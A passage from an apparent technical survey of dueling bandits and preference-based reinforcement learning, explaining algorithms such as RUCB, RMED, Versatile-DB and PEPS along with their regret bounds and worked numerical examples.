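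The proof shows that each pair can meet only so often. Suppose that all true probabilities lie within their bounds, and that i is the champion and j the challenger. Then u(i, j) is at least ½. Since the learner chose j as the challenger, u(j, i) is at least as large as u(b, i), which is at least ½ + Δ_i. The confidence interval for i beating j therefore stretches at least from ½ − Δ_i to ½. Its width is 2√(α ln t / n), so n can't exceed 4α ln t/Δ_i² by more than one duel. (If b itself is the champion, the same argument works with the gap of the challenger.)

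There are K(K−1)/2 pairs, so this argument gives a bound of order K² log T. A later version of RUCB adds a randomisation step that reduces the order to K log T (Komiyama, Honda and colleagues, 2015, *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem*). In simulations with up to 64 ranking functions and 4.5 million rounds, Zoghi and colleagues found that RUCB had 5 to 10 times less regret than SAVAGE, even though SAVAGE was given the horizon.

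### Double Thompson sampling

Confidence bounds are cautious. In round 107 of the example, the learner tests B again although B has lost 31 of 42 duels against A. Thompson sampling explores according to how likely an option is to be best given the data. Wu and Liu (2016), in *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits*, adapted it to duels. For each pair, the learner keeps a beta distribution with parameters wins + 1 and losses + 1, which describes its belief about the true win probability. In each round it draws from these distributions twice:

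1. It draws a win probability for every pair. The first option is the one that beats the most others in this draw.
2. It draws new win probabilities against the first option. The second option is the one with the highest draw, where the first option itself counts as one half.

B has 11 wins and 31 losses against A, so its sampled chance of beating A exceeds one half with probability about 0.001. In round 102, the learner would therefore duel A against itself with probability about 0.999.

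The algorithm still needs confidence bounds to rule options out. Wu and Liu give an example in which option 1 beats every other option with probability 0.501, while option 2 always beats every option except option 1. Option 2 beats almost as many options as option 1, and the duel between them is nearly even, so random draws would often rank option 2 first for a very long time. The algorithm therefore chooses the first option only from those that, according to their upper bounds, could still beat the most others. When choosing the second option, it excludes any that already clearly beats the first, since another duel between them would add little information.

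If no two options are tied, the regret is of order K² log T for Copeland winners and K log T + K² log log T when there is a Condorcet winner. For a fixed K, the K log T term dominates the second bound once T is large enough. Wu and Liu define regret by the shortfall in Copeland scores, but their proof bounds the number of bad duels, so it also applies to other definitions of regret.

### The lowest possible regret

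Komiyama and colleagues worked out how much regret is unavoidable on a given preference matrix, including the constant. They consider algorithms whose regret grows more slowly than any power of T on every matrix with a Condorcet winner. This condition excludes, for instance, a learner that always proposes A and has no regret if A happens to be best. For every such algorithm, expected regret divided by log T is in the long run at least

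Σ_i min_j (Δ_i + Δ_j) / (2 · d(P(i beats j), ½)).

The sum runs over all options i except b, and the minimum over the options j that beat i. Here d(p, ½) = p log 2p + (1 − p) log 2(1 − p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability p and a fair one. To rule out i as the Condorcet winner, the learner has to duel it about (log T)/d times against some j that beats it, and the bound assumes that the learner always chooses the j for which these duels add the least regret.

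The opponent that rules out an option with the least regret need not be b. In one of their examples, option 1 is b and beats options 2, 3 and 4 with probability 0.6 each. The other three form a cycle: 2 beats 3, 3 beats 4 and 4 beats 2, each with probability 0.9. Ruling out option 2 by duels with option 1 takes about 50 log T duels, each adding 0.05 to the regret, for a total of 2.5 log T. Duels with option 4 each add twice as much regret, but 2.7 log T of them are enough, so the total is only 0.27 log T.

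The same lower bound holds even if the learner knows in advance that the options have a total order. This knowledge may help early on, but it doesn't reduce the long-run rate.

Their algorithm, Relative Minimum Empirical Divergence (RMED), uses the lower bound to decide when to stop testing an option. For each option i, it takes every opponent that has won at least half of its duels with i, multiplies the number of those duels by d(observed win rate, ½), and sums the results to get I_i. It uses e^(−I_i) as the likelihood that i is the Condorcet winner. The learner keeps testing i as long as I_i exceeds the smallest total among the options by no more than log t plus a constant that depends on K. The simplest version, RMED1, usually tests i against the most likely winner. RMED2 instead uses the opponent that it estimates would rule out i with the least regret.

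A variant of RMED2 that knows T matches the lower bound exactly in the limit as T goes to infinity. At finite T, the regret bound also has a term that grows slightly faster than K², which could dominate for a long time if there are many options. In simulations at practical horizons, however, RMED1 had less than half the regret of RUCB on four of the five datasets, including the preferences of 5,000 Japanese people among 16 kinds of sushi. The exception was the cyclic example above, where RMED2 did much better. On 16 search rankers, using the best opponent instead of always using b reduced the unavoidable regret by less than 1.2 percent on average, so finding the best opponent may seldom be worth the extra effort with real preferences.

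*Copeland Dueling Bandit Problem* extends the approach to matrices without a Condorcet winner. It derives the corresponding lower bound for Copeland winners and presents an algorithm that achieves the bound but may be too slow to run, along with an efficient version.

### Two ordinary bandits playing each other

All of these algorithms have proofs written specifically for duels. In *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits*, Ailon, Karnin and Joachims (2014) sought to reuse existing algorithms for ordinary bandits. The simplest of their three constructions, Sparring, uses two bandit algorithms. One chooses the left option, the other chooses the right, and the one that chose the winner earns a reward. Dudík and colleagues later adapted Sparring to policies.

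Regret is hard to bound when each algorithm's rewards depend on an opponent that is also learning. Ailon and colleagues assume that every option has a hidden utility and that P(i beats j) = ½ + (u(i) − u(j))/2. Changing the opponent then shifts every option's win probability by the same amount, so the differences between them stay fixed. Even with this assumption, they could only conjecture a regret bound for Sparring, although it did best in their experiments. They proved bounds for Doubler and MultiSBM, which control the opponent more tightly. Doubler draws the left option from those that its bandit algorithm chose in the previous phase, and each phase is longer than the last. MultiSBM uses the previous round's right option as the new left option and keeps a separate bandit algorithm for each possible left option. According to *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments*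 (2018), MultiSBM improves on Doubler's bound by a logarithmic factor but, unlike Doubler, does not work for infinitely many options.

Without utilities, a change of opponent can reverse the order of the options. In the cyclic example, option 2 wins 90 percent of its duels against option 3 but only 10 percent against option 4. Each player therefore needs a bandit algorithm that handles arbitrarily changing rewards. Such algorithms typically guarantee regret of order √(KT), which grows much faster with T than log T does.

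### One algorithm for fixed and changing preferences

The two rates differ because one describes a fixed matrix and the other the worst case. On a fixed matrix, regret eventually grows as log T over the gap, but this bound is useless when the gap is tiny. With ten options, a million rounds and gaps of 0.001, (K − 1) log T/Δ is about 124,000, while a learner that never finds b has a regret of only ΔT = 1,000. As in the earlier comparison with Borda regret, the worst case is a gap just too small for the learner to detect. With about T/K duels per option, this gap is about √(K/T), or 0.003 in the example, and a learner that misses it in every round has a total regret of about √(KT).

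Saha and Gaillard (2022), in *Versatile Dueling Bandits*, achieved both rates with a single algorithm that requires no prior knowledge of whether preferences are fixed. They start from the same cancellation as Dudík and colleagues, written as an exact identity. Let a player's loss be the probability that its option loses. In a duel between i and j, the two losses add up to 1. If each player had instead chosen b against the same opponent, the losses would have added up to 1 − Δ_i − Δ_j. The difference, Δ_i + Δ_j, is twice the regret of the duel. The expected dueling regret is therefore the average of the two players' ordinary bandit regrets for any preference matrix, even one that changes from round to round.

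Any regret bound for ordinary bandits with changing rewards thus carries over to duels. Saha and Gaillard use a 2021 bandit algorithm by Zimmert and Seldin that achieves near-optimal regret for both fixed and changing rewards. Each player estimates the total loss of every option so far. A player sees a loss only for the option it chose, so it divides that loss by the probability of choosing that option, which makes the estimate correct on average. The player then chooses each option with probability roughly proportional to t divided by the square of the option's excess loss.

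A rough calculation shows why this gives logarithmic regret on a fixed matrix. Once the opponent mostly plays b, option i has an excess loss of about Δ_i t after t rounds. The algorithm then plays i with probability about 1/(Δ_i² t), which adds about 1/(Δ_i t) to the expected regret in round t. Summing over t = 1, …, T gives about (log T)/Δ_i.

The resulting algorithm, Versatile-DB, has expected regret of at most 4√(KT) + 1 against the best fixed option for any sequence of preference matrices. If the matrix is fixed and has a Condorcet winner, the expected regret is also at most

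Σ_i (4 log T + 12)/Δ_i + 4 log T + 1/Δ_min + 1.5√K + 8,

where the sum leaves out b. This was the first bound for general Condorcet problems to avoid both a factor of K² and a factor of 1/Δ_min². If an adversary falsifies some of the outcomes, the bound grows by only twice the total amount of corruption.

The bound is optimal only up to constants. If the gaps are small and comparing each option with b rules it out with the least regret, the lower bound of Komiyama and colleagues is about log T/(4Δ_i) per option, one sixteenth of this bound's leading term. The difference is far larger in the cyclic example, where the leading term is 40 log T for each losing option and the lower bound is 0.27 log T. Both guarantees are averages over many runs, and a single run can do much worse.

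In simulations with ten options, Saha and Gaillard found that Versatile-DB had the lowest regret overall, with double Thompson sampling close behind on some problems. Versatile-DB also did best when they randomly flipped 20 or 40 percent of the outcomes. Random flips are much milder than the adversary in the theorem, because they only shrink every margin by the same factor and so don't change the winner.

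*Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* extends Versatile-DB to a learner that proposes m options at once and sees only which one won. The learner fills the m places with copies of the two options that Versatile-DB chooses. Duels between copies of the same option shrink the margins by at most half, so both of Versatile-DB's rates still hold with larger constants. The paper also proves lower bounds of the same order.

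### Counting duels instead of regret

Sometimes the goal is only to name the Condorcet winner b with an error probability of at most δ, using as few duels as possible. The obvious method is to verify that b beats every other option, which takes about log(1/δ) · Σ_i 1/Δ_i² duels, a very large number if b wins only narrowly. *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* (Saad, Thuot and Verzelen, 2026) instead uses the fact that b must be the winner if every other option loses to something. This can take far fewer duels, but the learner first has to find, for each of the other options, an opponent that clearly beats it.

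To state their result, choose a number s_i for each losing option i, and let m_i be the margin of its s_i-th heaviest defeat. A randomly chosen opponent then beats i by at least m_i with a probability of about s_i/K, so the learner has to try about K/s_i opponents, with about 1/m_i² duels for each. The total cost has two parts:

- Exploration: Σ_i K/(s_i m_i²) + log(1/δ) · max_i K/(s_i m_i²)
- Certification: log(1/δ) · Σ_i 1/m_i²

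A small s_i gives a heavier defeat, which is easier to certify but harder to find. Saad and colleagues prove that if a Condorcet winner exists and δ < 1/6, their algorithm identifies it with probability at least 1 − δ. With the same probability, the number of duels is at most, up to logarithmic factors, the smaller of the number the direct method needs and the sum of the two parts above for the best choice of the s_i. The algorithm doesn't require the best s_i as input.

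Suppose b beats each of 100 other options by a margin of 0.01, while each of those loses to about 50 of the others by 0.25. For δ = 0.05, the direct formula gives 3 million duels and the indirect one about 8,000. The actual difference would be smaller, because the bound omits logarithmic factors, one raised to the sixth power.

In each round, the algorithm scores every remaining option by combining its result against the strongest opponent found so far with its typical result against weaker opponents, and then drops the lowest-scoring eighth. If the evidence at the end is too weak, it starts again with twice as many duels.

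They also prove that no algorithm with small enough error can always avoid the indirect cost. Suppose a matrix has a Condorcet winner, no ties and no margin above ¼, and δ is at most 1/12. Then for every algorithm with error at most δ, there is another matrix with the same winner, the same best s_i and the same margins m_i on which that algorithm needs about that many duels with probability at least δ. This hard matrix depends on the algorithm, so an algorithm may need fewer duels on a particular matrix if it happens to choose the right pairs to duel.

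In simulations with 64 options, their algorithm needed fewer duels than MidSearch, which is based on the direct method. Explore–Verify, an older algorithm that also looks for strong opponents, was sometimes competitive at this size but needed many more duels as the number of options grew to 900. The simulations used practical versions of all three algorithms, with numerical constants adjusted because the theory is overly cautious.

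### One procedure for identification and regret

Wang and Ding use a single procedure to find the winner and change only what the learner does with it. The learner starts with an arbitrary champion and divides the other options into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each block holds a knockout tournament, and its winner then meets the champion. In each match, the two options duel until the win rate is clearly different from one half. The Condorcet winner becomes the final champion if it wins all its matches, so mistakes and cycles among the other options don't affect the result. Larger blocks get a larger share of the allowed error, which keeps the total number of duels proportional to K rather than K log log K.

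Let g be the smallest margin between any two options. The guarantees, up to constant factors, are:

| Goal | After finding a champion, the learner … | Expected duels or regret |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the winner with error δ | stops | (K/g²) · (log(1/δ) + log(1/g)) |
| Low weak regret | keeps the champion in one slot and tests the others against it | (K/g²) · log(1/g), however long it runs |
| Low strong regret over T known rounds | duels the champion against itself | (K/g²) · (log T + log(1/g)) |

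Regret here counts each bad round as 1. If T is unknown, the learner alternates between increasingly careful searches and increasingly long periods of duelling the champion against itself. Strong regret still grows as log T.

The weak point is the dependence on g. Two losing options that are nearly tied can meet in a tournament and duel for a long time, although which of them is better doesn't matter. Wang and Ding construct a problem with four options in which the weak regret grows without limit as two losers approach a tie, while the winner's margins stay the same. In their experiments, the number of duels needed for identification grew about 4.6-fold each time g halved. At g = 0.05 or less, the first search didn't finish within a million rounds. If the learner knows a lower bound on the winner's smallest margin, it can stop long matches early, and g no longer matters.

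With 256 options and no near-ties, the version that is given T had lower strong regret after 100,000 rounds than every competing algorithm, including Versatile-DB, but the version without T did worse than two of the older algorithms.

Wang and Ding's bound for identification alone improves on Saad and colleagues' bound only in the logarithmic factors. The winner's margins can't be smaller than g, so even the direct method needs at most about K log(1/δ)/g² duels. Wang and Ding leave open whether an algorithm that isn't given any margins in advance can keep the identification guarantee while its strong regret depends only on the winner's margins.

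## Comparing whole trajectories in finite-state problems

In the bandit problems so far, people compare the options that the learner proposes. In problems with states, the learner chooses policies, each policy produces a trajectory that depends partly on chance, and people compare only the trajectories. As Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026) note in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, the one-bit label doesn't show how much better the winning trajectory was or which of its steps made it better. The learner also has to find out how its actions change the state.

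In principle, the learner could treat every policy as an option and run one of the algorithms for finite sets. But with S states, A actions and H steps there are A^(SH) deterministic policies. For six states, two actions and ten steps, that is 2^60, or about 10^18.

Ordinary reinforcement learning avoids this search by estimating the value of each action in each state, which is the expected total reward from that point on. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* that this approach doesn't carry over directly because comparisons don't determine the overall level of the rewards, so the learner can't get unbiased value estimates from them.

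### Credit assignment by regression

Deciding which steps earned a verdict is called credit assignment. Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, treat it as a regression problem. They describe a trajectory by how often it visits each state–action pair. Let x be the first trajectory's counts minus the second's, and let r be the unknown list of rewards, one for each pair. They assume a linear link, so the first trajectory wins with probability ½ + r · x, where the rewards are small enough to keep this between 0 and 1. Each episode of their algorithm, Dueling Posterior Sampling, has four steps:

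1. The learner draws transition probabilities and rewards at random from its current beliefs and computes the best policy for this draw.
2. It makes a second, independent draw and computes the best policy for that one.
3. It runs both policies and receives a label.
4. It updates its beliefs about the transitions from the moves it observed, and its beliefs about the rewards by Bayesian linear regression on all labels so far.

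Suppose a learner controlling a delivery robot knows that only two state–action pairs, taking a shortcut and scraping a wall, can have nonzero rewards. A trajectory with both wins half of 100 duels against a trajectory with neither. The two rewards must roughly cancel, but they could be 0.2 and −0.2 just as well as 0 and 0. With the weakest prior that Novoseller and colleagues allow, the learner's belief is 14 times wider in the direction that raises one reward and lowers the other than in the direction that changes both together. Random draws from this belief therefore often give the shortcut a positive reward and the scrape a negative one, and the best policy for such a draw takes the shortcut without scraping. If the resulting trajectory wins 70 of 100 duels against a trajectory with neither, the regression assigns 0.196 to the shortcut and −0.194 to the scrape.

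If the robot could never take the shortcut without scraping the wall, the learner could not separate the two rewards, but it would not need to, because every policy's total would depend only on their sum. This is one reason credit assignment is less of an obstacle than it seems. According to *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025), judging whole trajectories instead of single steps does not inherently require more data, as long as the data cover the relevant states and actions well. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) shows that replacing scores for whole trajectories with preferences between them changes only the part of its error bound that concerns the rewards.

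Novoseller and colleagues bound the regret of Dueling Posterior Sampling using the ratio of an episode's squared expected regret to the information gained about the optimal policy. If this ratio never exceeds Γ, the regret of one of the two policies over N episodes is at most the square root of Γ · N · (entropy of the optimal policy). The entropy is at most SH log A, so the bound depends on the number of policies only through its logarithm.

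They show that Γ is at most SA/2 if the learner knows the transition probabilities. If it has to learn them, this bound holds only asymptotically. They therefore obtain an asymptotic rate of S√(2AT log A) for the regret after T steps, averaged over the learner's prior, but do not show how many episodes must pass before this rate applies. Novoseller and colleagues expect the number to be small in practice, because the learner sees every transition but only one bit of information about the rewards. Xu and colleagues object that the estimates could take time exponential in H to converge. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (2025) presents a later posterior-sampling algorithm that starts from an offline dataset of preferences, and bounds how far the algorithm's final policy falls short of the optimum after a finite number of episodes.

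In simulations, Dueling Posterior Sampling clearly outperformed an older method that explores by taking random actions, and it was competitive with a posterior-sampling algorithm that saw every reward. One of the test problems, RiverSwim, has six states and a small, easily found reward that distracts from a larger one. On this problem, most versions of Dueling Posterior Sampling did better with moderately noisy labels than with almost noiseless ones. Labels without noise don't show how large a difference in reward is.

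### A dueling bandit in every state

Xu and colleagues gave the first guarantees that hold after a finite number of episodes. They run a separate dueling bandit in every state, which avoids both credit assignment and the search over policies. For simplicity, they assume that each state can occur at only one step of the episode.

Suppose first that the learner has a simulator that it can start in any state. For this case, Preference-based Policy Search works backwards from the last step and treats each state as a bandit problem whose options are the A actions. To compare two actions, the learner runs the simulator from that state twice, starting with a different action each time and then following the policy it has already found for the later steps. An annotator compares the two resulting trajectories. Because both runs use the same policy after the first action, the label is evidence about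 which action is better. With 20 states and five actions, the learner solves 20 bandit problems with five options each instead of searching through 5^20, or about 10^14, policies.

Errors add up over the H steps, so for the whole policy to be within ε of the best, the action chosen in each state can be only about ε/H worse than the best one. This takes about H²/ε² duels per action, or H²SA/ε² in total.

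Without a simulator, the learner has to reach a state before it can compare actions there. The second algorithm, Preference-based Exploration and Policy Search (PEPS), gives the learner an artificial reward of 1 for reaching the target state and 0 otherwise. The learner observes this reward, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can learn to collect it. Each time the learner arrives, it tries one of the two actions selected by the dueling bandit, and after two arrivals an annotator compares what followed. The learner can neglect states that no policy reaches with probability above about ε/S, because the expected total reward is at most 1 and mistakes in all these states together reduce it by at most about ε.

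The table gives how many comparisons and steps are enough to find a policy within ε of the best with probability 1 − δ, up to constants and logarithmic factors.

| Setting | Comparisons | Steps | Extra assumptions of the bandit subroutine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | H²SA/ε² | H³SA/ε² | strong transitivity |
| No simulator, same target accuracy in every state | H²SA/ε² | H³S²A/ε³ + H³S⁴A/ε | strong transitivity |
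| No simulator, no target accuracy | HS²A/ε² | H²S²A/ε² + H³S⁴A/ε | strong transitivity and triangle inequality |

In the last version, the dueling bandit keeps running until the episodes set aside for a state run out. The learner therefore uses every visit and becomes most accurate in the states it can reach most often. This reduces the first term of the step count but usually requires more comparisons. For H = 5, S = 20, A = 5 and ε = 0.1, the formulas give 250,000 comparisons with a target accuracy and a million without one. The step count falls only modestly at this accuracy, from about 1.25 billion to 1 billion, because learning to reach every state takes most of the steps in both cases. Any algorithm needs at least about SA/ε² comparisons, so the first two versions are within a factor of H² of the optimum.

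All these results require more than consistent annotators. Xu and colleagues assume that from any state, a policy with a higher expected reward wins its duels by a margin of at least a constant times its advantage. This can fail even when annotators judge individual trajectories perfectly. Suppose policy A always earns 3 points, B earns 5 with probability 0.4 and 2 otherwise, and C earns 4 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. An annotator who always picks the trajectory with more points prefers A to B in 60 percent of duels, B to C in 64 percent and C to A in 60 percent. B loses to A in most duels even though B has the highest expected reward, 3.2 points.

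Noise in the labels doesn't necessarily make the assumption hold. The earlier example of a safe and a risky policy also violates it, although its labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Xu and colleagues prove that their assumption holds if the link is linear, as do strong transitivity and the triangle inequality. All three also hold if transitions are deterministic and the better trajectory always wins with the same probability.

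*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang, Wei and Ying, 2024) proposes comparing batches of trajectories instead. Suppose one action earns a reward of 10 with probability 0.1 and a reward of 0.9 otherwise, while another always earns 1. The first has the higher expected reward, 1.81, but wins only 10 percent of single comparisons. With batches of 20 trajectories, it has the higher average whenever at least one of its trajectories earns 10, which happens 88 percent of the time. The algorithm applies a batched version of RUCB in every state, again working backwards. Its guarantee assumes that annotators always recognise the batch with the higher average reward. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is not much harder than comparing single trajectories if the batches are small, but rare outcomes require large batches.

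In simulations by Xu and colleagues, PEPS found better policies than Dueling Posterior Sampling from the same number of episodes, both in a small grid world and in random problems with 20 states. The comparison somewhat favours PEPS, because Dueling Posterior Sampling aims for low regret during learning rather than the best final policy.

### Keeping every policy that may be the best

Novoseller et al. and Xu et al. assume that a trajectory's reward is the sum of its step rewards. Pacchiano et al. allow rewards that depend on the whole history. For example, a delivery robot might earn a reward only if it visits the pick-up point before the drop-off point. As before, a trajectory τ has the reward φ(τ) · w, with d known features φ(τ) and unknown weights w, and the link is logistic. In this example, one feature could record whether the robot made the visits in the right order. Since the best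 action may now depend on what happened earlier in the episode, the candidates include all history-dependent policies.

Suppose first that the learner knows the transition probabilities. It can then compute φ(π), the average features of a policy's trajectories. In each episode, it does the following:

1. It estimates w by maximum likelihood, with a penalty on large weights.
2. It keeps every policy that no other policy clearly beats. A policy π stays if, for every other policy π′, its estimated reward is lower by at most γ · u(π, π′), where u measures the uncertainty about the difference between the two.
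3. It plays the two kept policies with the largest u.
4. It receives a label and updates u.

The uncertainty is u(π, π′) = √(xᵀV⁻¹x), where x = φ(π) − φ(π′). The matrix V starts as a multiple of the identity, and each duel adds xxᵀ for the pair the learner played. If n earlier pairs each differed by one unit in the same feature and in nothing else, u is about 1/√n for another such pair. It stays large for pairs that differ in features the learner has not yet compared. The multiplier γ is large enough that, with high probability, the true reward differences lie within the margins.

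The two policies must differ because the labels depend only on differences in features. An optimistic learner for ordinary rewards would pick the single policy with the highest plausible reward. If it played that policy twice, x would be zero and V would not change. The two trajectories might still differ by chance, but they would not be guaranteed to provide the information the learner needed, so it could keep playing a bad policy without ever correcting its estimate.

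Choosing the most uncertain pair also limits the regret. With high probability, the best policy π⋆ is among those kept. Each policy the learner plays has therefore passed a comparison with π⋆, so its true reward is at most 2γu below that of π⋆, where u is the uncertainty about this difference. The learner could have paired π⋆ with the played policy in step 3, so the pair it chose has at least as large a u. An episode can therefore have high regret only if its duel also reduces a large uncertainty. Over T episodes, the squared uncertainties sum to at most about 2d log T, so the uncertainties themselves sum to at most about √(2dT log T).

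To state the theorem, let B be the largest length of φ(τ), W the largest length of w, λ the strength of the penalty on large weights, and κ the inverse of the link's slope at BW. Theorem 1 holds for δ ≤ 1/e and λ ≥ B/κ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the reward regret, which also bounds the preference regret, is at most

(4κβ + 2α) · √(2Td log(1 + TB/(κd))),

where

- β = √λ · W + √(log(1/δ) + 2d log(1 + TB/(κλd)))
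- α = 20BW · √(d log(T(1 + 2T)/δ)).

Both β and α grow as √d, so for fixed κ, B and W the regret grows as d√T, up to logarithmic factors. This is close to optimal, and the number of states does not appear. (The abstract's version of this bound contains a factor S, which appears to be another symbol for W.)

However, κ can be very large because the logistic curve is nearly flat where one trajectory is much better than the other. It is about 150 for BW = 5 and 22,000 for BW = 10. If the features are sums over steps, B may grow in proportion to the episode length H, and κ then grows exponentially with H.

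If the learner has to estimate the transition probabilities, it makes two changes. It keeps more policies, to allow for errors in the estimated φ(π), and it favours pairs that visit rarely visited state–action pairs. Theorem 2 bounds the regret, up to constants and logarithmic factors, by

κd√T + H^(3/2) · √(SAdTH) + HS · √(AdTH),

with probability at least 1 − 15δ for all T at once.

The number of states affects the bound through errors in the estimated transitions. After n visits to a state–action pair, the error is about 1/√n, and over N visits these errors add up to about 2√N. Each policy takes TH steps, and the total error is largest when these are spread evenly over all SA pairs, which gives a term of order √(SA · TH). The third term has another factor of √S because the estimates must be accurate for all policies at once. For d = 10, H = 10, S = 20 and A = 5, the three terms are about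 10κ, 3,200 and 4,500 times √T. The errors from learning the transitions therefore account for most of the bound unless κ is in the hundreds.

The paper's abstract gives a smaller bound without κ, but the proof in the appendix supports the bound above. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites only the first term, κd√T, which leaves out the part of the bound that comes from learning the transitions.

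The greater difficulty is computation, because Step 2 compares every policy with every other and Pacchiano and colleagues give no efficient way to do this. Pavlovic and colleagues say it is unclear how to implement the algorithm, and they call preference-based algorithms for finite state spaces intractable even when there are few states. Their criticism is fair for this algorithm but not for PEPS, which never has to list policies. Later work extends the idea of keeping plausible policies to general function classes, where the search is no easier.

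### Several imperfect sources of preferences

So far, all labels have come from a single preference model. In practice, they may come from several annotators or from other AI models, each with its own biases. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies how much regret these biases cause.

In each of K episodes, the learner's policy produces one trajectory and a fixed reference policy produces another. Each of M sources then labels which trajectory it prefers. An ideal annotator would prefer the learner's trajectory with probability p, while source m prefers it with probability p_m. For each source, the deviation budget ω limits the sum of |p_m − p| over all episodes. Regret measures how much less likely the learner's policy is than the best policy to beat the reference policy, according to the ideal annotator.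 The reference policy's trajectories don't count towards regret.

Because the opponent is fixed, the learner plays the policy with the highest plausible chance of beating the reference, instead of selecting an informative pair. When it estimates the rewards, it gives less weight to comparisons it was very uncertain about, since a biased label there could shift the estimate a lot.

For rewards that are linear in d features and known transitions, Shi and colleagues prove that the regret is at most of order

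d√(K/M) + dω,

up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee less than about the larger of √(K/M) and ω. The first part reflects random noise, which averages out over the M labels. For the second, suppose there are two actions, and the ideal annotator prefers one of them to the reference with probability ½ + ω/K and the other with probability ½. If every source simply flips a coin, each stays within its budget, but the labels contain no information. A learner that has no other way to tell the actions apart picks the worse one half the time on average, for a total regret of ω/2.

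If K = 10,000 and ω = 100, each source's probabilities may be off by one percentage point on average. Ignoring d and constants, the upper bound is 200 for one source and 120 for 25 sources. More sources can't bring it below 100, because they may all share the same bias. Shi and colleagues also construct a problem in which a learner that pools all labels and ignores the biases has a regret of about ω√K, which here is 10,000, as large as the number of episodes.

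The budget is a demanding assumption, because an annotator whose probabilities are off by one percentage point in every episode uses up 0.01 · K, and the regret bound then grows in proportion to K. The guarantee is useful only if the average deviation shrinks over time, but the lasting differences of opinion that motivate the model may not shrink. The learner also has to set ω in advance. If it chooses √(K/M), the regret for known transitions is still of order d√(K/M), but the guarantee applies only if the true value is no larger than the chosen one.

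If the transitions are unknown and follow a linear model with d_P parameters, the bound becomes

d√(K/M) + ω(d + H·d_P) + √(H²·d_P³·K).

The last term does not shrink as M grows, because the learner sees only one trajectory from its own policy and one from the reference policy in each episode, however many sources judge it. Once M is large, extra labels therefore reduce the regret very little, and only more episodes help the learner estimate the transitions.

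## Adding context: linear models, neural networks and regression oracles

When a language model answers single prompts, there are no transitions to learn, but each prompt has its own preference matrix. Estimating each matrix separately would give no information about unseen prompts, so the learner needs a function shared across all prompts.

### A reward that is linear in features

The simplest shared function is a weighted sum of d known features, so that the reward is θ · φ(x, y) with unknown weights θ. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline*, suggest removing the last layer of a trained language model and using its inputs as the features, so that θ replaces that layer's weights. With the logistic link,

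P(y beats y′ given x) = σ(θ · z), where z = φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′).

As with trajectories, the label depends on the features only through their difference z. A feature with the same value for both responses cancels, so a duel between two equally accurate answers gives no information about the weight on accuracy.

Suppose the two features are accuracy and brevity. The learner has seen 100 duels between responses that differed only by one unit of accuracy, and 4 between responses that differed only by one unit of brevity. As in the algorithm of Pacchiano and colleagues, its uncertainty about the reward difference between two responses with feature difference z is proportional to u = √(zᵀV⁻¹z), where V is the sum of zzᵀ over past duels. In this example, u = √(z₁²/100 + z₂²/4). The estimated weights are 2 for accuracy and 0.5 for brevity. A new prompt has three candidate responses, A with features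 (0.9, 0.1), B with (0.8, 0.7) and C with (0.1, 0.9).

| Pair | Feature difference z | Estimated reward difference | u |
|---|---|---|---|
| B minus A | (−0.1, 0.6) | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| A minus C | (0.8, −0.8) | 1.20 | 0.41 |
| B minus C | (0.7, −0.2) | 1.30 | 0.12 |

The learner has never seen these responses, but it can already estimate fairly precisely how much better B is than C, because the two differ mostly in accuracy.

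The learner still has to choose a pair. It should not treat each pair as a single arm of an ordinary bandit, with a reward of 1 when the first response wins. *Optimal Algorithms for Stochastic Contextual Preference Bandits* (Saha, 2021) explains that the learner would then end up pairing the best response with the worst, since that is the duel the first response is most likely to win. In the example, it would propose B and C forever. Choosing the pair with the largest u is no better, because that pair is A and C, and C is almost certainly a poor response.

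Saha's algorithm, Maximum-Informative-Pair, combines the two considerations as the algorithm of Pacchiano and colleagues does, but chooses among responses instead of policies. After some initial random duels, the learner estimates θ by maximum likelihood in each round and keeps every response that no other response beats by η · u or more in estimated reward. It then proposes the pair of kept responses with the largest u.

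With η = 2, C drops out because it trails A by 1.20 and the allowance for that pair is 0.82. A trails B by 0.10 with an allowance of 0.60, so both stay. The learner proposes A and B, which differ mainly in brevity, the feature whose effect is most uncertain.

### Why the number of options drops out

The multiplier η comes from an ellipsoid of plausible weights around the estimate. The true θ lies inside it with high probability, and when it does, the estimated reward difference for any pair is off by at most η · u. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions that many duels have covered and wide in the others. Saha's η is of order κ√(d log T), where κ is again the inverse of the link's smallest slope.

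By the same argument as for policies, the regret in round t is at most 2ηu_t, where u_t is the uncertainty for the proposed pair. The sum of the u_t stays small because each duel multiplies the determinant of V by 1 + u_t². The determinant is the product of d eigenvalues. If all feature vectors have length at most 1, the sum of these eigenvalues grows by at most 4 per round, so after T rounds the determinant is at most about (4T/d)^d. Taking logarithms shows that the sum of the u_t² is at most about 2d log(4T/d), so the u_t add up to at most about √(2dT log(4T/d)). Multiplying by 2η gives a regret of order κd√T, up to logarithmic factors.

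One factor of √d comes from estimating d weights, and the other from exploring d directions. The bound doesn't depend on the number of options K, because the same ellipsoid limits the error for every pair. In Saha's simulations with ten features and 1,500 rounds, the final regret hardly changed as K grew, while algorithms that ignore the features did much worse.

Saha's second algorithm removes one factor of √d. If the learner chose its duels without regard to earlier outcomes, the error for a single pair would be only about κu. The algorithm sorts the duels into stages to preserve this independence, but covering all K options introduces a factor of √(log K). For 4,096 features and the 10^511 possible hundred-token responses, this replaces a factor of 64 with one of about 34. The guarantee also requires a very long run of random duels at the start, well over 100 billion by Saha's formula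 when d = 10 and the true θ has length 1. In the simulations, which were far shorter, the simpler algorithm often did better, though it fell behind as d increased.

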